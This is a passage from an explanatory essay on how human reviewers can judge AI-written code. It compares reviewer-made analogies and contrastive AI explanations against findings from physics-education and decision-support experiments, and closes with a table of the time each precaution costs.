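### Having the reviewer make the analogy

The reviewer could write an analogy instead of reading the AI's. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which students learned more from analogies they made themselves than from those they were taught. A person who has made an analogy is also more likely to know where it fails.

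Their own study shows how readily people make analogies, but not whether they learn from them. The researchers asked 839 university physics students to explain a graph of the energy between two atoms. The curve falls to a lowest point at the distance where attraction and repulsion balance. When explaining it to a second grader, 39% of the students used an analogy. AI systems that the students prompted to do the same task used one 96% of the time. When asked to explain the graph through an everyday interest of their own, 96% of the students used an analogy. The students' 96% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded 404 students who had left questions unanswered, some of whom may have been unable to think of an analogy.

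Making an analogy helped some students see what they didn't understand. About 36% found it difficult to explain the graph through their own interests, and some of them blamed their grasp of the physics. One student found it easy except for "the part I feel pretty shaky (and pretty wrong) about". Wiley and colleagues found a similar benefit when readers judged their understanding by whether they could explain a text.

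Other students did not notice their mistakes. One compared the curve to a story and put the climax at "the very top of the curve", apparently without realizing that the point that matters is at the bottom. A physics teacher would see the misunderstanding immediately, so a reviewer's own analogy is most useful if someone who knows the system reads it.

In the permission example, the reviewer might compare the program to a doorman who checks a guest list in the office and then remembers whom he has let in. To complete the analogy, the reviewer has to decide whether the doorman remembers the guest's face or only that somebody was allowed into that room. This question leads to the second fault. But most people would assume that a doorman remembers faces, and a reviewer who assumed this without checking the code would have an analogy that doesn't match the program the AI wrote.

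### Contrasting the AI's choice with the likely alternative

The last precaution is to use contrastive explanations, which give the AI's reasons for choosing its answer over the one the person would probably have chosen. Unlike the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment, these are still arguments for the AI's answer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested such explanations on 628 adults recruited online. Participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people, such as a retired woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. They made five choices alone, 14 with help from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them, and five more alone. For the retired woman, the contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice from other people's earlier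 answers.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during the 14 choices | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Correct afterwards, without help | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 58% | 58% |

People learned more from contrastive explanations than from ordinary ones (p = .02), but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. On the choices where the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The test was hard because the AI's wrong suggestion was always a mistake people commonly make, and the alternative in the contrastive explanation was wrong too. How competent people felt was also unrelated to how much they learned (r = 0.01).

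In a contrastive explanation of the permission change, the AI might write that the reviewer probably expected the program to delete an answer when the company withdraws permission, but that the program keeps it for the full 15 minutes to avoid extra work for the database. This would expose the problem with old permissions. The AI couldn't expose the second fault this way, because it hasn't detected that its program differs from what the reviewer expects. Judging by the experiment, the explanation might help the reviewer more with the next decision than with this one.

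### What the precautions cost

The times in the table are rough estimates for this one change, and two of them draw on the experiments. Sirnoorkar and colleagues gave students an hour for 14 questions, or about four minutes each. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants an average of $2.70 at a target rate of $12 an hour. That implies about 13.5 minutes for 24 choices and some questionnaires, so reading an explanation can't have taken much more than half a minute.

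| Precaution | Reviewer's time | Participants in the research | Reveals old permissions? | Reveals answers filed without a name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping with its limits | 2 minutes | School students and trainee teachers | Probably | Only if the AI knows |
| Comparing two cases | 10 minutes | Undergraduates and business students | Probably | Only with suitable cases |
| Predicting and testing | 10 minutes | Adults recruited online, who chose before seeing advice | Yes | Yes |
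| Making an analogy | 5 minutes | University students | Possibly | Possibly |
| Contrastive explanation | 1 minute | Adults recruited online | Probably | Only if the AI knows |

The experiments on stating limits, comparing cases and making analogies studied only students and trainees, and none had people review software. The last two columns are judgements about the example, not experimental results.

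All five precautions would take nearly half an hour, so a reviewer who used them on every change would get through about 17 changes in an eight-hour day. The AI can write the quick ones itself, but they depend on it knowing what is wrong. For a change that affects who can read the salaries folder, the reviewer would do better to spend ten minutes checking it with two test accounts, whether or not the phone analogy made sense.
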